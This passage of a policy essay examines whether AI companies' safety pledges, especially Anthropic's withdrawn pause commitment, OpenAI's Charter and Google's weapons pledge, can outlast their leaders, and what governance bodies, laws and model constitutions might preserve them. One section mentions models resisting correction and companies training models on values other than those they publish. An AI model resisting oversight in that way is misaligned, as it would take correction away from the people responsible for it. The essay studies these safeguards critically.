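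The outcomes depend less on how firmly people believed in a commitment than on who could end it and what they would gain. Southwest's managers and Meta could each end their commitments alone, and both expected more profit from doing so. Anyone who wanted to loosen Rickover's rules needed Congress. Merck could probably have stopped its donation without anyone's permission, but it would have saved only the cost of the drug and angered many people.

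### Why these cases prove little

I compared these organizations knowing how each story turned out. In September 2024, all the commitments would have counted as lasting, because Southwest still had free bags and no history of mass layoffs, and WhatsApp had no ads. The free bags lasted 54 years, longer than either Rickover's order or Merck's donation has lasted so far.

The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Both commitments that lasted require people to do something, such as train operators or ship tablets, while the ones that ended required a company not to charge fees, dismiss employees or show ads. Commitments to ongoing work may last longer because they create jobs and budgets that people will defend. But Naval Reactors is also a government program with no shareholders, and Merck gave away a drug that its recipients could not have bought. Southwest had competitors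 and activist investors, and WhatsApp belonged to an advertising company.

Four organizations are too few to decide between six explanations, particularly when several predict the same thing. The most useful additional case would be a company with outside shareholders and strong competitors that has kept refusing a large, legal profit for decades after its founder left. A program that decayed despite legal protection as strong as Rickover's would also help, because it would show how much of his success to credit to the law.

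## What has happened to safety pledges at AI companies still led by their founders?

Southwest and WhatsApp dropped their commitments after their founders left, but several AI companies have changed their safety pledges with a founder still in charge. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which he co-founded in 2021, and Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which in February 2026 absorbed xAI, the AI company he founded. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder, but Demis Hassabis leads its AI unit, Google DeepMind, which grew out of a company he co-founded in 2010.

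In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman and Musk responded favorably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies racing for customers and investors should police themselves. The companies' record with earlier pledges is some evidence on that question, and it also helps test the six explanations, because there was no successor to forget or disown those pledges.

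### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic (2023) called it a "public commitment" to a framework that "will evolve over time". Critics of the company's later changes stress that the policy was a commitment, while the company's defenders stress that it was expected to evolve.

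The policy consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), with higher numbers for stricter sets.

Under these rules, if Anthropic's models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved, it would have to pause until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic acknowledged this when it announced the policy, writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, the company described its commitment to pause or delay as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

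*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces an exception through the footnotes of Anthropic's policy. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened it to any competitor about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, though it would also press the American government to act. In principle, this made the whole policy conditional on what competitors did. Yet in May 2025, Anthropic still opened version 2.2 by describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

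Anthropic also loosened several smaller rules during these years and recorded the changes on its website. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below. Two months later it activated ASL-3, the first level the commitment would have covered. That same month, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand.

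Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change. It said, for instance, that the three-month deadline had led teams to test often rather than well. These reasons are plausible, but each change also removed a requirement that the company had just missed or would soon have had to meet.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which does not contain the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons.

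The danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available before such studies finish.

Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had done little. Anthropic said that policymakers had come to care more about competitiveness and economic growth, and that there had been little progress on safety at the federal level in the United States.

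Finally, Anthropic thought that no company could put some of the later safeguards in place alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND on protecting AI models from theft. RAND had concluded that the highest security level in the report, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

An argument about competition lies behind all three. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. The company concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

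Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply. It says it rejected that option because loose definitions would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Instead, it repealed the pledge openly, so outsiders could see what it had given up.

### What replaced it

Under version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is continuing anyway.

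Some promises to delay remain, but most of them depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
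| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close and some of them are careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

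In the last situation, which may well be the most common, a company would give up the most by keeping a promise to pause. Downs and colleagues judged the depth of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. By that standard, Anthropic removed the deepest part of its commitment.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalled Anthropic employees repeatedly saying in private that the RSP, unlike the company's vaguer promises, was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

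Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on the day of the change, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

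Economists also use Karnofsky's image of Ulysses tied to the mast to describe precommitment. Ulysses could not untie himself, but the people Anthropic's policy restrained could also loosen it, because the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and its board approves them.

He is right about the text, but readers misread it partly because the company had singled out the pause as the policy's most notable feature and put the exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pledge and failed to correct it. Even so, they came to view the change fairly favorably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred honesty about this to a promise it would not keep. They worry more that other companies, many of which modeled their policies on Anthropic's, will weaken their own without adding similar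 reports.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* then asked where he had called it empty beforehand. The request was reasonable because anyone can claim afterward to have expected a promise to fail.

### What Anthropic kept

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and has kept them. They include software that screens conversations for help with chemical or biological weapons, limits on who can get exemptions, and protections against theft of the models. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do.

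Amodei says that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological filters as a selling point against it, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). But Anthropic describes the burden of ASL-3 as reasonable. The company therefore kept the safeguards it had already built and could sustain, and gave up a promise about safeguards it did not yet know how to build. The filters are also part of the company's daily routine, while a promise to pause cannot become part of that routine.

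Anthropic has met some of its new goals. One was to develop an automated way of finding weaknesses in its filters that would do at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record this as complete in October 2026, almost three months early. Because the company chose the goal and judged the result, this is better evidence that it takes the Roadmap seriously than that the Roadmap makes it do things it would rather not do.

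### The threshold arrives

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, which took effect on April 2, it stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It accurately called this a clarification, since a company can pause without a policy that says so. Later that month, version 3.2 strengthened oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 mainly revised a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 loosened a requirement to share completely unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance, so that only 200 or more employees must receive them.

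Anthropic also twice reworded its threshold for automated research. One way to reach it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Anthropic judged in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that it had not reached this point. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold in July. It calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, but most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

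On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this conclusion on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, and that it has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check.

According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 kept this threshold from the old policy, where it was the highest for AI research. Under the old pledge, Anthropic would therefore have had to show that its safeguards were adequate, stop, or invoke the exception for careless competitors. Under the new policy, it plans to do more security research, test its models' behavior more thoroughly, and record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for threats. Protection against thieves backed by the most powerful states,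 which would probably be the hardest part, is only a recommendation to the industry.

Amodei has since added some restraint. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but repeated the case for slowing down. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. During the delay, it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

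The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. But the promise is precise enough that anyone with access to Anthropic's records could check whether it waited 14 days, whereas people could argue indefinitely about whether a safeguard was adequate.

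### OpenAI's Charter and mission

OpenAI promised in its April 2018 Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, a more radical commitment than a pause. The Charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the final stage of building AGI would become a race without time for safety. The promise might typically take effect when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

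The promise states clearly what OpenAI would do, but not when it would have to do it. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, is careful enough and is close enough to success. In the fall of 2026 it was competing hard with Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful. OpenAI could say that Anthropic does not meet the conditions, or that OpenAI is just as close to AGI itself. A company can keep such a promise in place for years without ever being restricted by it.

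OpenAI has changed its mission statement more openly. In its tax filing for 2023, it gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, it dropped the word "safely" and gave its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

The change in wording is weaker evidence of a broken commitment than it seems, because the new version closely follows the mission in the 2018 Charter, where OpenAI dealt with safety separately. The word "safely" also hadn't obliged the company to do anything in particular. The loss of the phrase about financial return may matter more, because it described a limit that OpenAI no longer wanted as it restructured its business to raise more money from investors.

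In October 2026 OpenAI also rewrote its Model Spec, a public guide to how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the guide around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others cover harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI removed much of the detailed advice on style because, it said, more capable models need judgment for cases that instructions do not cover. It still sets firm limits on what the models may do, so the rewrite does not repeal a safety pledge. But outsiders will find it harder to show that a model has violated a value than a specific instruction.

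### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage with AI. Pichai responded that June with a set of AI principles. They listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. He said Google would continue other work with the military.

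Google removed the list in February 2025, while Pichai was still chief executive. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior executive, pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead it. Google now promised appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The 2018 list had clearly ruled out building a guided missile, but the new principles leave that decision to someone's judgment.

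When Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they reportedly got Google to agree not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In 2018 he signed a public pledge not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. Google's change did not itself break that narrower pledge.

WhatsApp's founders, who had also sold their company in 2014 with an assurance from the buyer, left when they disagreed with its plans. Hassabis stayed, and in 2025 he co-signed a post announcing that Google was dropping a related rule. He may have changed his mind about the dangers of abstaining, or he may have had little say in the decision. Either way, keeping a founder in the company does not guarantee that he will defend its original limits.

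### Temptation or changed circumstances?

Succession cannot explain these changes. Amodei led Anthropic both when it made the pledge to pause and when it withdrew it, and Pichai issued Google's list and was still in charge when the company deleted it. Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made its original commitments, so the staff working on the policy had partly changed. But Amodei himself defended the revision in October 2026, saying that the company needed the flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

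Nobody had forgotten the pledges either. Anthropic's identity may have made its pledge easier to drop. Amodei describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible development can succeed and other companies copy it. The pledge fitted that idea in 2023. But he also thinks the strategy works best if Anthropic is among the leaders, and a company that believes this can see a long pause as a betrayal of its mission.

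Time inconsistency fits Anthropic's case well. Much of the pledge's benefit came early. Eleven other companies adopted similar policies, and Amodei says many of the people Anthropic hired joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. The main burden would have come only when a model reached a high threshold. Anthropic withdrew the pledge less than nine months before it announced that it had reached one.

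Changed circumstances are another possible explanation, but they fit some of Anthropic's reasons better than others. Anthropic says it learned only from experience how ambiguous the thresholds were. Governments also did not act as it had hoped. But it says it recognized in 2023 that it probably could not achieve some of the later safeguards alone, a difficulty the pledge was supposed to cover.

Anthropic has also made sacrifices that a company that cared only about winning would have avoided. It had its powerful Mythos models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei estimates that the delay gave up much of a several-month lead. Mowshowitz agrees that such choices required large sacrifices but thinks that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

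Records from 2023 would help separate the two explanations. If Anthropic's leaders expected governments to regulate AI and competitors to match the pledge, circumstances did turn out differently from what they expected. If they privately expected neither, they could foresee what keeping the promise would require them to give up, and they abandoned it as that sacrifice approached. The same test applies to Google, whose leaders must have known in 2018 that other companies and countries would build military AI.

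A company's response to competitors adopting strong safeguards would be even more informative. A company that had dropped its pledge only because of its competitors should restore it, while one that had given in to temptation would look for another reason not to. Anthropic's policy includes a version of this test. The company promises to match careful competitors, but it also decides whether they are careful enough for the promise to apply.

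Anthropic's behavior toward proposed laws is evidence of whether competition is the only obstacle to restraint, because if it is, the company should welcome a strict rule that binds everyone. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) argues that a company that builds dangerous technology because it cannot stop the race has an even greater duty to change those circumstances. Anthropic supported California's AI safety law and says it argued for a stronger version. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI has criticized it for sharing a draft federal bill that would override many state laws and, in his view, make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system.

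The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 could also reflect either the temptation to put the present first or worry about competitors. In Strotz's model, a leader tempted by the present tends to favor short delays now and long ones later, and Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. But a leader worried about competitors would also adopt a short wait alone and recommend a longer one for everybody. A law that imposed the longer wait on all of Anthropic's competitors could help show which explanation is right, because competition would no longer be a good excuse if the company then sought an exemption.

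## What could make an AI company's safety commitments outlast its present leaders?

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). Its rules already cover the departure of most of its seven founders, but they mainly determine who will choose the directors. Whether those directors keep the company's safety commitments will also depend on its procedures, jobs, documents, models and legal duties.

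### Checks before a release

AI companies release models every few months, so a check before each release can become routine. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant decisions to develop or release models. Specialists draft the regular Risk Reports, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the drafts. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about it.

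The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear about the decision afterward. They have to approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

Several other steps come too late to stop a model. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after concluding that a model it is using internally is significantly riskier than earlier ones. Outside reviewers have 30 days to comment on a Risk Report, and the company need not wait for them. A successor could therefore publish every report on time without holding a model back. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of capability, which would be harder to treat as a formality.

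### Safety offices

The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts, interprets the policy and oversees the resources for carrying it out. The role resembles the directorship of Naval Reactors, but the policy sets no term or qualifications for it. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders, according to Anthropic's announcement when Kaplan took over in 2024. A founder can probably refuse a chief executive more easily than another employee can, so their time in the job is weak evidence of how much authority the office itself has.

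Other employees have some ways to enforce the policy. They can report suspected violations anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any report about the officer. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. The employees who see unredacted Risk Reports could challenge a misleading public version.

A company can weaken an office without abolishing it, for instance by giving it fewer staff or a lower rank. A chief executive who joined OpenAI now might assume that its safety teams had always been under a research executive.

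### Written reasons

Kletz wanted plants to write the reason for a rule beside the rule. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and logs the reasons for changes. It has also disclosed some of its own lapses, including, in 2024, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

A successor could learn a lot from this log, but most of it is about why Anthropic changed or removed rules. Someone who wanted to loosen another rule would find plenty of precedents there. To defend a rule, employees would need an equally good account of why the company adopted it and what the company expected to give up by following it.

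### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust is meant to be an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its single special share lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The share carries no right to profits and never expires (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders jointly hold another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining three directors.

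*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The Trust can block some major decisions, but Anthropic has not disclosed the terms, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026). To save a particular safeguard, the trustees would therefore probably have to persuade the directors or replace them.

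Even the Trust's board majority is not fully secure, because one of its four directors holds a "designated" seat. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a board committee can reject the Trust's choice for that seat, or its attempt to remove the director without cause, and let employees vote on the matter. The Trust can therefore be sure of choosing only three of the seven directors by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

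The Trust had also left one of its seats empty in October 2026, so its directors made up only half of the board. The LessWrong writer loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter then in force.

OpenAI's history suggests that employees may not side with a body that challenges their leader. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company fired Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not run the company without its staff. Anthropic's employees may be more willing to back the Trust, but many also own shares.

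It is unclear who could abolish the Trust. Before the listing, the charter gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust, and converting its share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. Anthropic has not published the Trust's agreement, but loops presumes that it allows some large majority of shareholders to dissolve the Trust. Abbe gave every Zeiss employee a copy of his statutes, so employees could tell when someone broke them, whereas outsiders might not even learn that Anthropic's trust agreement had changed.

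The Trust will matter most after the founders leave. Their special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have, for 90 days, remained in the company that holds it. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile buyer to replace them quickly, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. But Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Its four trustees come from global health, economics, national security and physics. Since trustees choose their own successors, later trustees could also lose interest in safety without anyone amending the Trust's rules.

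### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the new for-profit company. Delaware's attorney general said at the time that the Foundation's safety and security committee could also require safety measures, including halting the release of a model. Anthropic has not disclosed any power this direct for its Trust.

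But most of the people holding that power were the people it was supposed to check. At the outset, every Foundation director also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired the safety committee. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made the Foundation's control a condition of accepting the restructuring, so removing that control could mean a legal fight with two states. The states could do much less if the safety committee kept its powers but never used them.

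One reason to limit such bodies is that any body strong enough to protect a commitment against a company's owners can also make mistakes that cost those owners a lot of money. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had an independent board that its owner, Unilever, could not easily remove. After the board opposed selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, several American states sold pension fund investments in Unilever worth almost $1 billion in total. Jesse Fried, a law professor, told Fortune that the structure was "an ill-considered arrangement" because the board's members could do as they liked, however much it hurt Unilever.

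### Constitutions for models

An AI company can also put some of its commitments into its product. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a public document it calls a constitution, which describes how they should behave and why. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar purpose. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

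A model trained this way could act somewhat like an employee who believes in the founders' principles, but the company could run unlimited copies of it, and it would not quit. As models take over more of the company's research, a leader who wanted to drop a commitment would need fewer people to agree, so having models trained this way could become important.

But whoever controls training can create a model with different values. Anthropic has deliberately left this possible. Its constitution gives high priority to models not undermining human oversight, because a model that resisted correction could be dangerous if its training had gone wrong. The constitution also covers only general-purpose models, so Anthropic can train specialized ones differently.

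A new leader could leave the published constitution unchanged while training models on something else. Anthropic wants the AI that searches its development records to look for this kind of decoupling too, but its warnings would help only if the people who received them were willing to act on them.

### Laws that require safety frameworks

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If a company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. That makes it much harder to drop a promise silently, the way many companies dropped their climate targets. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which was signed in December 2025 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, similarly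 requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Companies still decide much of what their frameworks contain. Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from the documents it uses to comply with laws such as SB 53, so California can't necessarily enforce a promise made in the policy. California's fines are also small, at up to $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes, so a future leader would have more reason to fear the publicity than the fine.

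### Who could remove each carrier?

| Carrier | Who could remove it | Likely cost | Would a new leader notice it was gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release checks | Anthropic's board, if the chief executive and safety officer propose it | Public criticism | Probably, if staff were used to waiting for approval |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | The same people | Public criticism; almost nothing if the title survives | Perhaps not |
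| Written reasons | Managers, by no longer writing them | Almost nothing | Only when someone asked why a rule existed |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Unclear, because the agreement is secret | Probably a public fight | Yes, because it chooses most directors |
| OpenAI Foundation's control | Its own board, subject to the attorneys general | Possible legal action by two states | Yes |
| Model constitution | Whoever controls training | Little, since the company trains new models anyway | Only if someone compared it with the training |
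| State laws | State legislatures, or Congress by overriding them | A political campaign | Yes, because the company's lawyers would |

The carriers closest to daily work are the easiest to remove. The Trust, the Foundation and the laws are better protected, but they mostly determine who makes decisions and what the company must publish. Anthropic could extend some of that protection to daily work by requiring the Trust's consent to dismiss the Responsible Scaling Officer or loosen the policy. The board now only has to consult the Trust about changes to the policy.

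### Founder control works both ways

As it prepared to list its shares, Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes for the first time to protect them from shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Investors like those who pressed Southwest for higher profits would have little direct power over them. But the founders could also use their votes to support dropping a commitment, and Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta did not protect WhatsApp's rule against ads.

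Anthropic's arrangement is safer than control by one person. Most of the founders have to agree on how to vote their special share, and if they can't, it follows the public shareholders' votes. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which should make profit less tempting. But their voting power won't shrink as they give shares away, and founders with smaller stakes would lose less if the company lost its good reputation.

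### Early rules may suit later AI badly

Research on imprinting gives a reason not to make rules too permanent. András Tilcsik (2014) studied employees at two information technology companies and found that they performed better when business conditions resembled those they had experienced as newcomers. He called this match *imprint-environment fit*. People who learned the job when money was plentiful, for example, were less prepared for lean times. The study concerned individual performance, but company rules can go out of date in the same way.

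Anthropic has already revised some of its safety commitments. Its 2023 policy required stricter safeguards once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, Anthropic decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify those safeguards. It also dropped a rule about how much computing power to use in drawing out a model's abilities, because new research could make such specific methods obsolete. If a law had fixed these details, staff might still be running outdated tests.

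But a leader tempted to break a promise can make the same argument. An AI company could borrow the Zeiss foundation's requirement of outside approval and apply it to any change that lowers the level of protection, while letting its technical tests change freely.

### Do lessons from slower industries apply?

The methods that worked at Zeiss and in the Navy may be too slow for AI companies. Abbe's statutes at Zeiss came after long practice, and Naval Reactors spends a long time on training. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, and a fast-growing company soon runs short of experienced people to teach new staff.

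Lessons from the failures probably transfer better to AI companies. La Porte's managers mistook a low injury rate for safety without the pressure of rapid growth, and a fast-growing company has even less time to discover such a mistake. But speed could also help, because a company that releases several models a year often practices its release checks. They could become habits sooner than in an industry that builds a plant once a decade.

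### Signs that a commitment has taken hold

DuPont's surveys rated La Porte "World Class", so a company's own measure of its safety culture would not be enough. Better evidence would be costly conduct that did not depend on a founder:

- Someone who is not a founder delays a valuable model, and the chief executive accepts the decision. The six-week training delay that Amodei announced in November 2026 does not meet this test, because he is a founder.
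- The Trust or the Foundation's safety committee uses its powers against management's wishes, and employees continue to work under the decision.
- An employee reports a serious breach, the company confirms it publicly, and the employee still has a good job there a year later.
- People hired long after the company adopted a rule can explain its purpose and apply it to a case its authors did not foresee.
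- The company keeps its safety staff and budget through a bad year.

A company could arrange some of these without giving up much, for instance by delaying a model that was not ready anyway. A delay would be much more convincing if the model was ready to sell and a competitor took the lead while the company waited.
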